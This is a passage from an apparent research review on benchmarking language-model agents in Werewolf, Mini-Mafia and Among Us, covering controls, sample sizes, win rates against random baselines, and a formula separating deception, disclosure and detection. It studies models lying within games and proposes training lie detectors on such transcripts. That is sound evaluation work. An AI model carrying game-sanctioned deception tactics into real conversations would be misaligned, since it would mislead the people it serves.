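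To measure one side, the researcher has to hold the other side fixed. *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* did this with prompts, testing four kinds of village against the same wolves and then four kinds of wolf against the same village. Costa and Vicente fixed two of their three roles and tested ten models in turn in the third. The scores depend on the chosen opponents. Because companies retire models, an opponent with downloadable weights is safer for a trial that somebody may want to repeat.

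If one model plays all the villagers and another plays all the werewolves, the villagers can use writing style to tell who is on their side. In Werewolf Arena, GPT-4 wrote long, formal speeches and Gemini wrote short, emotional ones, and both seemed able to recognise the other team by its style. Assigning models to seats without regard to role removes this clue, but the teams are then mixed, and working out how much each model contributed to the results takes many more games.

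### Control players

Control players have no skill, or a known amount of it. The simplest control fills every seat with a program that votes at random. At (7, 2), the wolves should then win 77.1% of games, provided that they may also vote for each other. Ten thousand such games take almost no time to run and give a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points, which helps reveal faults in the code. The researcher should repeat the check at (8, 2), where the wolves' win rate differs by 30 percentage points between the two common rules for ending the game.

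Next, model wolves can play against villagers who vote at random. Persuasion can't change random votes, so the result measures only how well the wolves coordinate. If the wolves always agree on which villager to vote for, they should win 89.6% of games.

A subtler control hides the wolves' roles from the wolves themselves. The program deals the roles as usual but tells every agent that it is an ordinary villager, then kills a random villager each night. No agent's behaviour can then depend on its role, so the wolves should win 77.1% of games whatever the agents say. If they win clearly less often, the software is leaking the roles, perhaps through the order of names in a prompt.

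A mostly scripted agent can expose weak opponents. *Team 14 submission for Werewolf AGI-thon* describes one that entered a tournament for agents. In every game, the bot claimed to be the seer and accused a random player. If the real seer objected, it said that the moderator had added a second one. It ignored nearly everything the others said, yet it came first in the preliminary tournament and fifth in the final. All the agents used the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, and many evidently failed to apply the rule that the game has only one seer. A researcher who didn't know about the script might have mistaken the bot's ranking for skill at deception.

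### Names, seats and memory

The program should randomly reassign names, seats and roles for every game. In Costa and Vicente's games, players called Bob won 2.2 percentage points more often than players called Diana. This difference is small, but it would affect every result in a trial that always gave a wolf the same name.

*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) added a jester, a player who wins only by being voted out, and tested whether notes from earlier games helped models play the role. In the main runs, the jester always had the same name. As the jester, GPT-4.1 won seven of ten games without notes and six of ten with them. When Mittal shuffled the roles and ran about 30 games per condition, the notes raised its win rate from 63% to 93%. Ten games per condition are too few to show whether the fixed names or chance caused the first result.

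A trial also needs a fixed rule for what agents remember. Mittal gave every agent the full history, which takes more tokens as the game goes on. Werewolf Arena relies partly on the agents' own summaries. When the history no longer fits, the Kaggle software keeps the latest 75% of it. An agent that has lost the first day's speeches can't catch a wolf contradicting them, so shorter memories favour wolves and may make them look like better liars than they are. Summaries can also protect an agent. In the tournament, the leading teams summarised other players' messages before passing them to the model, which removed much of the scripted bot's nonsense.

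Testing agents that carry notes from one game to the next requires several separate series of games. Games in the same series share accumulated notes, so a hundred games in one series provide less evidence than a hundred independent games.

### What to record

The log should let a reader reconstruct what each player knew at any moment. The Kaggle software stores every event with a list of who may see it, and collects the model's private reasoning and public action in separate fields. Foaster also records each player's intended vote before and after a message. In *WOLF* (2025), the speaker and the other players rate every public statement for deception and classify it as omission, distortion, fabrication or misdirection.

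Votes alone are a poor record of what players believe. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that capable models usually agree on a target during the discussion, so the final vote mostly reflects conformity. A player may suspect the right person but vote with the group to avoid attention.

A speaker's role doesn't show whether a statement is a lie. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Tells of a Lying Machine* that wolves can state facts and villagers can be mistaken. To count lies, a researcher has to compare each statement with what its speaker knew. The speaker's private reasoning helps, but it is written at the program's request and may not be the real cause of the action.

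The log should also include the exact prompt. Costa and Vicente cut their instructions from about 800 words to 12, and the models' deception scores under the two versions correlated at only 0.5. Prompts can also contain strategic advice. The tournament's *Rules for Agents* told every player that the seer should be cautious about revealing the role, so a seer who waited may simply have been following that advice.

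### How many games

For a true win rate p and n games, the 95% margin is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 30 games and a true rate of 77%, that is

1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23/30) ≈ 0.15,

or 15 percentage points either way. A result of 65% would therefore be unremarkable.

A better way to choose n is to start from the smallest difference worth finding. Suppose the baseline is 77% and the researcher wants an 80% chance (called 80% power) of noticing if the true rate is 67%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of games is

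((1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23) + 0.84 × √(0.67 × 0.33))/0.10)² ≈ 149.

Thirty games would detect that difference only about one time in six. Halving the difference to five points raises the number of games needed to about 580. If wolves really win 89.6% of games, it takes only about 75 games to distinguish that rate from the 77.1% baseline.

A calculated baseline also reduces the number of games needed because it has no sampling error. To distinguish a model that wins 77% of its games from another that wins 67%, a researcher needs about 315 games for each, or 630 in all.

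Published trials vary widely.

| Games per setting | Trial | Margin at a true 77% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Bailis and colleagues, Foaster, Mittal | about 26 points |
| 30 | *Strategy Adaptation* | 15 points |
| 100 | Costa and Vicente | 8 points |
| 500 | Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, testing rules | 4 points |

The margin for ten games is only a rough guide, since it would extend past 100%. In Werewolf Arena, each pair of models played ten games, only five with each model as the wolves. Bailis and colleagues call their game balanced partly because five of the six models won 40–60% of their self-play games as villagers, or two or three games out of five. A village with a true 23% chance of winning would get that result nearly one time in three, so it is weak evidence about any single model, although five models together are better evidence.

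Simple games make large samples practical. In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu ran 90,720 four-player games in which one player has a different secret word from the other three.

The sample size is the number of games, because speeches and votes within one game influence each other. Cui and colleagues analysed 5,404 statements from 150 games and calculated uncertainty by game. A researcher measuring detection lift should do the same, for instance by resampling whole games.

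The researcher should also decide when to stop and how to treat crashed games before looking at any results. Checking the results five times during the trial, and stopping at the first significant one, raises the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

### Common failures in the logs

Misread rules often show up in the speeches, as when nobody objects to two seers. Team 14 saw agents vote out a player who claimed to be the doctor after a save, although nobody else had claimed the role. A short quiz before the game, asking how many seers there are and when the wolves win, would catch many such errors. Some models can't play at all, and *Strategy Adaptation* dropped Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B for this reason. A trial that drops models should name them, because its results then describe only models that can follow the game.

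Invalid votes are easy to miss because the software usually repairs them. Costa and Vicente's program replaces an unreadable vote with a random valid one, so a model with formatting trouble resembles a random voter and its results move towards the baseline. The Kaggle software allows some retries and then forfeits the turn, which can change who has a majority. Mittal's program counts a malformed bid as zero, so the agent seems quiet. The researcher should log every repair and report the rate for each model and role.

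When a doctor saves someone, nobody dies that night, which changes whether the number of voters is odd or even. In an eight-player game that opens with a night, a first-night save leaves eight players to vote instead of seven. Under the parity rule and random elimination, and ignoring later saves, this lowers the village's chance of winning from 22.9% to 15.6%. With nine players, the same save raises it from 15.6% to 29.8%. Tied votes that eliminate nobody have similar effects. The researcher should therefore record the state (n, m) before every vote and compare the vote with chance in that state.

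Models may also recall stock strategy from their training instead of reasoning about the game they are playing. A model that does this would tend to play the same way after a rule changes. Mittal's jester is a good test, since wolves lose at once if the village votes the jester out. The prompt included a warning about this, but GPT-4.1's wolves still voted for the jester on the first day in 60–70% of games, much as they might join a vote against any suspicious villager in the ordinary game. Renaming the roles or changing the ending would also test for this.

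A model that refuses to lie may confess, step out of the game to explain its principles, or play a wolf who says only true things. Its low win rate would look like a lack of skill, so the researcher needs to search its private reasoning for objections to lying. Some software hides refusals. In Mini-Mafia, for example, the other players see a wrongly formatted message as silence, so a refusal can look like a quiet turn unless the log keeps the original text. The prompt should state that deception is part of the game, as Costa and Vicente's does.

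A trial needs to count accidental confessions separately. In one of Foaster's games, a wolf wondered aloud why the wolves had attacked Alice, who had survived. Only the wolves and the witch could have known that she was the target. The wolf then claimed to be the witch, so it was willing to deceive.

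## How language models' win rates compare with theory

Villages of language models usually win more often than they would by eliminating players at random. In the eight-player test game, with two wolves, a seer and a doctor, random elimination gives the village a 22% chance of winning. Most published win rates for models' villages in that game are between 40% and 80%. But most of these villages had a seer, so a high win rate alone doesn't show that anybody caught a lie.

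*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested the widest range of models, ten in all, on a six-player version of the game. The table compares its results and those of four other trials with the village's chance of winning under the parity rule if every vote removed a random player. Every line-up includes at least one special role, so that chance is only a reference point and not the value of the game under best play. Unless otherwise noted, one model played every seat, and the wolves won the games that the village lost.

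| Trial | Models (year of release) | Line-up | Games | Village won | Random elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf Arena | Six, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (2023–24) | 8 players: 2 wolves, seer, doctor | 5 each | 40–60% for five of the six | 22% |
| *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | as above | 30 | 60% | 22% |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, standard rules | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | as above | 500 | 73% | 22% |
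| The same, tournament rules | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | as above | 500 | 57% | 22% |
| He and colleagues | GPT-5-mini (2025) | 6 players: 2 wolves, seer, witch | 60 | 63% | 8–13% |
| The same | GPT-4o (2024) | as above | 30 | 60% | 8–13% |
| The same | Eight others (2024–25) | as above | 30 or 60 each | 10–50% | 8–13% |
| The same, mixed play | All ten | as above | 270 | 44% | 8–13% |
| The same, mixed play without discussion | All ten | as above | 270 | 27% | 8–13% |
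| Mittal, no jester | GPT-4.1 (2025) | 10 players: 2 wolves, doctor | 11 | 100% | 29% |
| Mittal, with a jester | GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B (2024–25) | 10 players: 2 wolves, doctor, jester | 60 | 37% (wolves 8%, jester 55%) | 19% (wolves 58%, jester 23%) |

Few researchers make this kind of comparison themselves. Three of seven evaluations compare their results with some form of random play, counting the five trials in the table, Foaster's ranking, and Huang and Xiao's experiments. Huang and Xiao use random elimination. Bailis and colleagues, who built Werewolf Arena, simulated players who vote independently at random. A third team, He and colleagues, used a program that picks every action at random for both the wolves and the village. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues consider the exact equilibrium of a game with free conversation too hard to compute, so they judge the fairness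 of their rules by self-play.

The comparison depends on which kind of random play is the baseline. He and colleagues find that the wolves' Elo advantage over the village was on average only 23 points smaller among the models than in their random games, a difference of about three percentage points in win rate. But the wolves in those random games also vote and kill at random, so weak wolves can offset weak villagers. Random elimination makes only the village's vote random, so it is the better test of whether a village votes well.

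### Eight players, a seer and a doctor

In Werewolf Arena's 2024 results, the village already won more often than expected under random elimination. The five models in the 40–60% range together won at least 10 of 25 self-play games as the village, compared with an expected five or six.

*Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* used the same line-up in 2025. With the platform's ordinary prompts on both sides, GPT-4o-mini's wolves won 40% of 30 games, compared with 78% under random elimination. In further games, agents on one side at a time rated how likely each other player was to hold each role, then chose either to support probable teammates or to attack probable opponents. Wolves using this method won 60%, still 18 points below the random-elimination figure. With 30 games in each setting, a rise from 40% to 60% would happen by chance about one time in eight, so it's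 unclear whether the method helped.

The village won 73% of games with the full method, and 80% when it chose between supporting and attacking without first rating anyone's role. With the ratings alone, it won 45%. The paper suggests that inaccurate ratings may have hurt the village's results. These differences are also uncertain, and 45% of 30 games is not a whole number, so the number of games may have varied. The paper also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025), whose wolves were stronger relative to its villagers than GPT-4o-mini's were.

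In the most precise measurement, by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's village won 73% of 500 games under the standard rules, 51 percentage points more than it would with random elimination. Pilot games had shown that villages could do this by having the seer reveal their role immediately and the doctor protect the seer every night after that, which gave the village a new report it could trust each morning.

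A fairer comparison for Gemini 3 Pro's village is Wang's theoretical win rate of 47%, which is for eight players with a trusted seer but no doctor. Gemini's village won 26 percentage points more often. It had a doctor, which must account for some of the difference, but nobody has calculated how much. GPT-4o-mini's 60% win rate is also higher than 47%, but it comes from only 30 games, so the difference could be due to chance.

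For its tournament, Kaggle blocked this tactic by barring the doctor from protecting the same player two nights in a row. After this and other changes, the village's win rate dropped to 57%. Random elimination gives the village a win rate of about 22% under either set of rules, because a doctor who protects people at random hardly affects the result. The random baseline therefore doesn't reflect rule changes that matter a great deal to players who share information.

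### How much the village owes to talking

In the six-player game, He and colleagues replaced the doctor with a witch, who has one potion to save the wolves' victim and another to kill a player. Dead players' roles stay hidden. With random elimination, the village has a 13.3% chance of winning if the first victim dies and an 8.3% chance, as in Foaster's game, if the witch saves the victim. Judging by the number of first-day votes, the stronger models' witches appear to have saved the first victim nearly every time, so 8.3% is the better baseline for those models.

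In self-play, villages played by GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o beat these figures by about 50 percentage points. Gemma 3 12B's village won 10% of its games, and its wolves' 90% is the only win rate in the table that reaches what wolves would get from random elimination.

He and colleagues then asked how much of this came from conversation. They reran 270 mixed games, in which one model played the whole village and another played both wolves, keeping the same models and roles but removing the discussion. The village's win rate fell from 44% to 27%. Models reason in writing as they speak, so removing the discussion also removed some of their thinking. To account for this, each player in a third set of games reasoned privately instead of speaking. The village won 31% of those games, so most of the drop came from not hearing the other players.

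Silence probably hurt the villagers more by keeping the seer's report from them than by hiding the wolves' slips. In silent games, the seer still voted for a wolf 60% of the time, but the other villagers' accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, about what random voting gives. Talking lets villagers both share the seer's findings and spot liars, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Silent villages' win rates were still 14 to 19 percentage points higher than random elimination would give. A seer can vote on private knowledge, and a witch can poison a wolf, without any discussion.

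### A village without a seer

The game closest to the theory is a control that Mittal ran in 2026. It has two wolves and a doctor but no seer, so nobody in the village receives reliable information about anyone else. GPT-4.1 played every seat, and the village won all 11 games. Random elimination would give it a 29% chance in each, and at that rate 11 wins in a row would happen about once in 850,000 attempts. (Mittal's description leaves open whether this game had ten players or nine. With nine, the chance would be 20%.)

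With eleven games, the true win rate could be anywhere between 74% and 100%, but even 74% is 45 points above the baseline. The wolves' behaviour must have given them away. In the games with a jester, the other players rated the wolves' statements much more suspicious than those of ordinary villagers or the doctor. Mittal concludes that voting for whoever looks most suspicious is enough to win the two-sided game, without considering what any other player wants.

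### Why a jester breaks the comparison

Mittal added the jester to make that habit fail, since the village and the wolves both lose if players vote the jester out. With a jester in the game, GPT-4.1's village won only about a third of its games. Mittal ran 60 games, ten for each of three models with notes from the jester's earlier games and ten for each without. The wolves won 5 of the 60, and never more than two of the ten in any setting.

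The usual recurrence doesn't fit this game because removing the jester ends the game. In a version that tracks the jester, leaves out the doctor and assumes the wolves kill any non-wolf at random, random elimination gives the wolves a 58% win rate, the jester 23% and the village 19%. The models' wolves won 50 percentage points less often than this baseline, while the jester and the village both won more often.

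These percentages are a weaker benchmark than the two-sided baseline. In the ordinary game, whatever one side gains the other loses, and eliminating players by lottery guarantees the village a fixed chance of winning however well the wolves play. A jester gives the wolves and the village a common enemy. If the wolves happen to kill the jester on the first night, their chance of winning under random elimination is 70%, compared with 56% if they kill a villager, and the village's is 30% instead of 17%. How often each side should win therefore depends partly on whether two sides can cooperate against the third, so no single figure describes best play.

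The wolves' 8% win rate is also a poor measure of how well they lied, because in most of GPT-4.1's games they defeated themselves by joining the first-day vote against the jester. The figures above suggest that killing the jester at night was a good move, although Mittal counts it as a second kind of self-sabotage. The jester did not ruin a winning position for GPT-4.1's wolves, since they had also lost every game of the control. The jester's wins almost entirely replaced wins for the village.

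### Whether stronger models change the balance

Stronger models play both sides better, and in self-play the village seems to gain more. The clearest example is GPT-5-mini, the top-rated model in the trial by He and colleagues. Against the nine other models, it won 96% of its games as the village and 89% as the wolves. When it played against itself, the village won 63% of games.

GPT-5-mini's 89% win rate as wolves falls within the 87% to 92% that wolves would win if the village eliminated players at random. Across the whole tournament, wolves won 56% of games. GPT-5-mini's wolves therefore seem to have cancelled the advantage that other villages got from talking and from their special roles, without making the villages they faced do clearly worse than chance.

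Among the weaker models, the trend isn't smooth. In self-play, the villages of the two lowest-rated models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, won 43% and 42% of games, well ahead of the much stronger Gemma 3 12B. Their villagers weren't good at finding wolves, but their wolves cooperated poorly, and a village can beat the baseline because its opponents play badly. In the tournament, Qwen3-1.7B's wolves cast 36% of their votes against each other, whereas GPT-5-mini's never did.

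Foaster's 2025 ranking shows large differences between models playing as wolves, but ratings can't show how the models compare with theory. GPT-5 had a wolf rating of 1508, compared with 1242 for Grok 4 Fast Reasoning and 1107 for GPT-5-mini. On the usual Elo scale, GPT-5's 266-point lead over Grok 4 Fast Reasoning corresponds to winning about 82% of the time.

Foaster's rules also complicate the comparison. The players elect a mayor who breaks tied votes, and GPT-5's wolves always ran for the office and nearly always won it. At (5, 2), if the villagers vote at random and the two wolves collude, letting a wolf break ties cuts the chance of voting out a wolf from 14.1% to 3.1%. An elected sheriff with one and a half votes, as in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), would have the same effect when a wolf holds the office. Winning the election takes persuasion, but the rule then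 helps the wolves whether or not they persuade anyone afterwards.

The newest models with published results are those available in February 2026, which played 31,472 mixed games on Kaggle. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rate each model by how much more often its side wins than a rival's does in the same role, averaged over a mix of roles and rivals. The ratings range from 0.1% for Gemini 3 Pro to −6.8% for GPT-5 mini, with GPT-5.2 at −1.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 at −1.3%. The spread is only about seven points, partly because one player in a game of eight has limited influence on the result.

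Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did well both as wolves and on the village side, while GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning lowered their side's win rate when they played the seer, perhaps because they couldn't report what they knew without attracting suspicion. These ratings fit the idea that general ability helps on both sides, but they don't show which side gains more when every player improves. Nobody seems to have published Werewolf win rates for the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 generation.

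### What prompts and training change

A model's win rate depends partly on its instructions. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-5-mini read the records of ten games it had played against itself and wrote a page or two of strategy. Wolves given this advice won 67% of 60 games against ordinary villages, up from 37% without it. The advice included settling on a consistent persona before starting to lie.

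Another set of advice, which GPT-5-mini wrote and revised from the rules alone, cut the wolves' win rate to 18%. The advice was to call for a trial vote against somebody to see who would defend them. Both wolves called for a trial vote on day one in 95% of games, and 82% of the village's votes then went against the wolves. The same model's wolves won from 18% to 67% of games depending on a page of advice. All of these rates are below the 87–92% that random elimination would give them.

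Further rounds of play and rewriting didn't increase the gain. Wolves with the second, third and fourth versions of the advice won between 47% and 55% of their games. These wolves only faced GPT-5-mini's ordinary village, so the advice may have been suited to that one opponent.

Reinforcement learning changes the program itself by rewarding it for winning. According to Mittal's survey of earlier work, Zelai Xu and colleagues (2023) had a language model propose actions and trained a second program to choose among them, which raised the level of play to one comparable with people's. Wu and colleagues (2024) used a language model for the talking and a separate program, trained on records of 19,000 games, for the reasoning. Xu and colleagues later used counterfactual regret minimisation, which aims directly at an equilibrium.

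*CaM-Wolf* (2026) describes an agent trained from Qwen2.5-72B (2024) that clearly outperformed other agents built on the same model. With every model and prompting method tested, wolves won considerably more often than villages. The paper attributes this partly to the natural advantage of an informed minority, but mainly to villagers' difficulty in weighing incomplete information. The wolves' higher win rate isn't enough to show that villagers have this difficulty. Even when every villager reasons without mistakes, two wolves should win 77% of games that reach the first vote with seven players and 87% with five, so villages that lose 70% of such games are doing better than chance.

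Researchers usually measure trained agents against untrained ones, which shows that training helped but not how close either side comes to its theoretical value. The hard part of calculating a floor for the village's win rate is finding the wolves' best response to a fixed village strategy. Training wolves against that strategy could help find it.

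## Separating the abilities to deceive, to inform and to detect

When a village wins more often than its baseline, the wolves may have lied badly, the seer may have reported well, or the ordinary villagers may have judged well. The win rate alone can't separate these explanations, and it also depends on which models play the other roles. As a wolf, Claude Opus 4.1 won 57% of its games when GPT-4.1 Mini played the village, and 15% when Grok 3 Mini did. Those figures come from Mini-Mafia, which Costa and Vicente designed to measure each skill separately.

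### One night, three survivors

Mini-Mafia begins with a wolf, a seer and two villagers. At night, the software always has the wolf kill one of the villagers and the seer check the wolf. The three survivors then talk for two rounds, in messages of at most 200 characters, and vote simultaneously. The village wins only if they remove the wolf.

Since the seer and the wolf normally vote against each other, the villager decides the game. The wolf has to deceive the villager, the seer has to share what they know and be believed, and the villager has to detect who is lying.

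Costa and Vicente tested each model in one role at a time, while a single model, which they call the background, played the other two roles. Ten models, three roles and five backgrounds make 150 settings of 100 games each. This total includes five combinations in which one model plays every role, and it counts each of them three times, once for each role, so there are 140 different combinations.

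### The formula

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Costa and Vicente propose that three numbers predict the wolf's probability of winning, p:

logit(p) = v × (m − d).

Here m is the wolf's ability to deceive, d is the seer's ability to disclose, and v is the villager's ability to detect. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so p = 1/(1 + e^(−v(m − d))).

If a wolf with m = 1 faces a seer with d = 2 and the villager has v = 0.5, the logit is −0.5 and the wolf wins 38% of the time. A sharper villager, with v = 2, cuts that to 12%. Against a weak seer with d = 0, the same wolf wins 62% of the time when v = 0.5 and 88% when v = 2.

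A higher v can help the wolf, because v measures how strongly the villager responds to the difference between the two speakers. A villager with v = 0 picks either speaker with equal probability, while one with a high v sides with whoever makes the better case, even if that is the wolf.

The formula assumes that a model's number for a role stays the same whoever else is playing. It also assumes that the odds depend only on the gap between m and d, and that reversing the gap reverses the odds, so a wolf and a seer of equal skill each win half the time. Costa and Vicente derive the formula as an approximation for small gaps, so it should be least reliable when one speaker is far better than the other.

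When v is fixed, this is the Elo formula on a different scale, and as with Elo ratings, the numbers have no natural zero. Their scale is also arbitrary, because doubling every m and d while halving every v leaves all predictions unchanged.

### What the ten models did

The published counts give these win rates for each model's side across 500 games in each role. The margin of error is about four percentage points.

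| Model | As wolf | As seer | As villager |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40% | 71% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 72% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 71% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35% | 73% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 33% | 63% | 63% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28% | 74% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 50% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25% | 68% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 50% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 23% | 56% |

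A model's rank in one role poorly predicts its rank in another. GPT-5 Mini, which ran with minimal reasoning, had the highest win rate as the seer but was below average as a wolf and as a villager. Its lead over the next few models as the seer is within the margin of error.

As the villager, Grok 3 Mini voted for the wolf in 85.7% of games. Claude Sonnet 4, a larger and more expensive model, did so in 50.6%, no better than a coin toss. In one game, the seer named the wolf in her first message. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it was leaning towards believing her, but then voted her out.

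Much of the difference between seers comes from whether they disclosed what they had found. GPT-5 Mini disclosed its finding at once in 99.8% of games. Llama 3.1 8B never disclosed in 69.9%, and its village won only 23% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from eliminating one of the three survivors at random. A seer who holds back can also look guilty. In one game, Mistral 7B played a seer called Charlie who said he needed more evidence against the wolf he had already checked, and referred to "Charlie and myself" as if they were two people. Claude Sonnet 4 found the phrasing suspicious and voted him out. The loss counts against Claude Sonnet 4 as a villager, even though the seer had given it very little information.

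DeepSeek V3.1 was the most successful wolf. In one game, after the real seer accused it, it claimed to be the seer and said it had checked the third player and found a villager. The third player knew this was her role, so she took the claim as confirmation and helped vote out the real seer. But the wolf could tell her role without a check, because the real seer had just identified himself.

Costa and Vicente suggest using such transcripts to train lie detectors, labelling the wolf's statements as deceptive and the seer's as truthful. The wolf's statement in this game was true about the villager but false about how the wolf knew, so a single label wouldn't describe it.

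### The last word, and the name

Seers gained 7.1 percentage points by speaking last and wolves gained 6.0, both relative to the average over all speaking orders. The difference is larger when the two cases are compared directly. Wolves won 41.5% of games when they spoke last and 28.3% when the seer did, a 13-point gap that is larger than the differences between most of the models in the table. Villagers gained nothing from speaking last, as one would expect, since they have nobody to win over.

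Names mattered less. Bob, the most successful name, was only 2.2 points ahead of Diana, the least successful. Costa and Vicente propose adding a small term to the formula to represent how much the other players trust the wolf's name. They also report a mild advantage for male names, but it is only 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.5, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Comparison with the theoretical bounds

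In a game with a wolf, a villager and a seer who has found the wolf, the earlier calculations gave the wolf a 1/2 chance of winning if it knows who the seer is and speaks at the same time as the seer. If it doesn't know and the players speak in turn, a sensible village can limit its chance to 1/3. Mini-Mafia's wolves don't know who the seer is at the start, and they won 35.4% of games overall.

The wolf's overall win rate was close to 1/3 only because of which models happened to take part. It ranged from 1% to 83% across combinations of models. Wolves won 16% of games against Grok 3 Mini as the villager, well below 1/3, which is possible because the bound assumes that the wolf plays as well as it can. They won 77% with Llama 3.1 8B as the seer, far above both bounds, because both calculations assume that the seer speaks up. They won 46% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the villager, close to the 1/2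 that a coin toss would give them.

Both bounds also assume that everyone knows the seer is alive and has found the wolf, but Mini-Mafia's players don't know this. Their prompt describes ordinary Mafia without mentioning that the night's events are fixed, and they learn the victim's name but not the victim's role. A villager who believes the prompt and assumes that the wolf kills at random should think the victim equally likely to have been the seer or the other villager. A surviving seer who chose whom to check at random would have checked the wolf one time in three. For the villager, the chance that the seer is alive and has found the wolf is therefore only 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

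This changes how the villager should react to an early accusation. Suppose the first speaker claims to be the seer and says the third player is the wolf. If wolves open with that lie more than one time in six, the speaker is more likely to be the wolf than a seer with a real result. Under the fixed night, the seer always has the result, so the speaker is at least as likely to be the seer as the wolf, however often wolves lie.

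Many villagers in the published transcripts ask why the seer happened to check the right player, or why the seer revealed the result so soon. Those doubts are more reasonable than they seem to a reader who knows that the software arranged the night's events, because the villagers don't know this. A fair comparison with the bounds would require telling the players about the arrangement. Running the games with and without telling them would also show how many of the villagers' mistakes come from not knowing about it.

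### How well the formula predicts

Costa and Vicente tested the formula with five-fold cross-validation, repeatedly fitting it to four fifths of the combinations and predicting the win rates of the rest. The Brier score, here the average squared difference between predicted and observed win rates, was 0.0073, compared with 0.0312 for predicting the same average win rate for every combination. The square roots of these scores give typical errors of about 8.5 and 18 percentage points. Even a perfect formula would have a typical error of about 4.4 points, because each observed rate comes from only 100 games.

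That is a good result for such a simple formula, but its errors are largest where wolves win most often. The games with Llama 3.1 8B as the seer suggest why. Wolves won 74% of them when Mistral 7B played both the wolf and the villager, and 72% when Grok 3 Mini did. Grok 3 Mini was the better wolf, and the counts from the other games imply that its v is several times Mistral's. Under the formula, both differences help the wolf when the seer is this weak. Even if Grok 3 Mini's v were only three times Mistral's, the formula would predict that its wolves win at least 96% of these games.

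The likely explanation is that a sharp villager can compare an unconvincing seer's case with a rival's and pick the stronger, but has nothing to compare if the seer stays silent. The number d combines the seer's willingness to speak with their ability to persuade, and measuring the two separately might fix the formula where it fits worst.

The cross-validation also could not test any of the 720 line-ups of three different models that ten models can form, because two of the three roles always shared a model. Sharing could matter if agents recognise and trust their own style of writing. Among the five background models, wolves won 30.7% of games when the seer and the villager shared a model, and 33.2% when the wolf and the villager did. Recognition would shift the win rates in that direction, but so could differences in skill, and a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

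The three numbers are also not fixed properties of a model. Costa and Vicente ran one test with a 12-word prompt and a second that also extended the discussion from two rounds to eight. Deception scores in the second test again correlated at only 0.5 with those from the main experiment, so a value of m describes a model under one prompt and one length of debate.

For four-player games in which the wolf chooses its victim at random, they suggest a two-part version:

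p = 2/3 × (the original formula) + 1/3 × g.

The first part covers games in which the seer survives. In the second, the wolf has killed the seer and faces two villagers. The wolf's chance of winning from there is g. If the wolf accuses one villager, the other must judge between them much as before. If it accuses nobody, the vote is random and the wolf wins 2/3 of the time. Nobody has tested this version. Its first part still assumes that a surviving seer has checked the wolf, so to describe ordinary play it would need another term for seers who checked somebody else.

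### Evidence from newer models

Newer models have superseded all ten models tested in Mini-Mafia, which date from 2023 to 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. Adding one model would take 1,500 short games against the five original backgrounds, if those background models are still available. Until somebody tests newer models, the rankings are best read as a demonstration of the method.

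The closest newer test uses Among Us, a video game in which players do tasks around a spaceship while hidden impostors, the equivalent of wolves, kill them. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) ran 8,718 games with 21 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Before and after every meeting, players estimated how likely each of the others was to be an impostor. An impostor's deception score is how much the other side's suspicion of it falls during the meeting.

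In self-play, average suspicion of the impostor rose for all 21 models. Mirakhor then had different models play each other and rated them by their wins. The ratings for the uninformed side correlated at 0.81 with how accurately a model identified impostors. The impostor ratings correlated at only 0.22 with the deception score and at 0.47 with a measure of survival and progress. Mirakhor concludes that impostors win by killing efficiently and staying alive, without successfully deceiving anyone.

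The conclusion is too strong. Suspicion might have risen further if the impostor had kept quiet or told the truth, but the experiment didn't test this. With 20 models, a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.6. The software also supplied impostors with alibis and rejected remarks that gave them away, so the scores don't reflect unaided lying. But the data give good reason to doubt that an impostor's win rate measures deception, especially when the impostor can win by surviving until time runs out.

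Other experiments isolate one side of the conversation. To study the speaker's side, He and colleagues counted how the other players in two elimination games, Survivor and Dead Last, voted after a player first called for a vote against someone. When GPT-5-mini made the call, 74% of the other players' votes went to its target, compared with about 24% by chance. It was the most persuasive model tested, which fits its success as the seer in Mini-Mafia.

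To test detection, Cui and colleagues gave five models single statements from 12-player games and asked whether an ordinary wolf or an ordinary villager had made each one. The models were right 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a statement carries some information about the speaker's role even without a seer's report. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 40 open-weight models the same 1,224 accusations to rule out differences in what the listeners heard. Models that already trusted the accuser became about equally suspicious of the accused whether the accuser was a villager or a wolf.

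## Checking votes and beliefs against correct inference

The most direct test of a village's judgement is its detection lift, the number of wolves it voted out divided by the number expected by chance. The expected number is the sum of m/n over all the recorded votes. A village that votes out 12 wolves when 8 were expected has a lift of 1.5.

### From hits to wins

To turn a lift into a win rate, multiply the chance of hitting a wolf in the recurrence by the lift, k, and leave everything else alone. For seven players and two wolves under the parity rule, our own calculation with k = 1.5 goes as follows:

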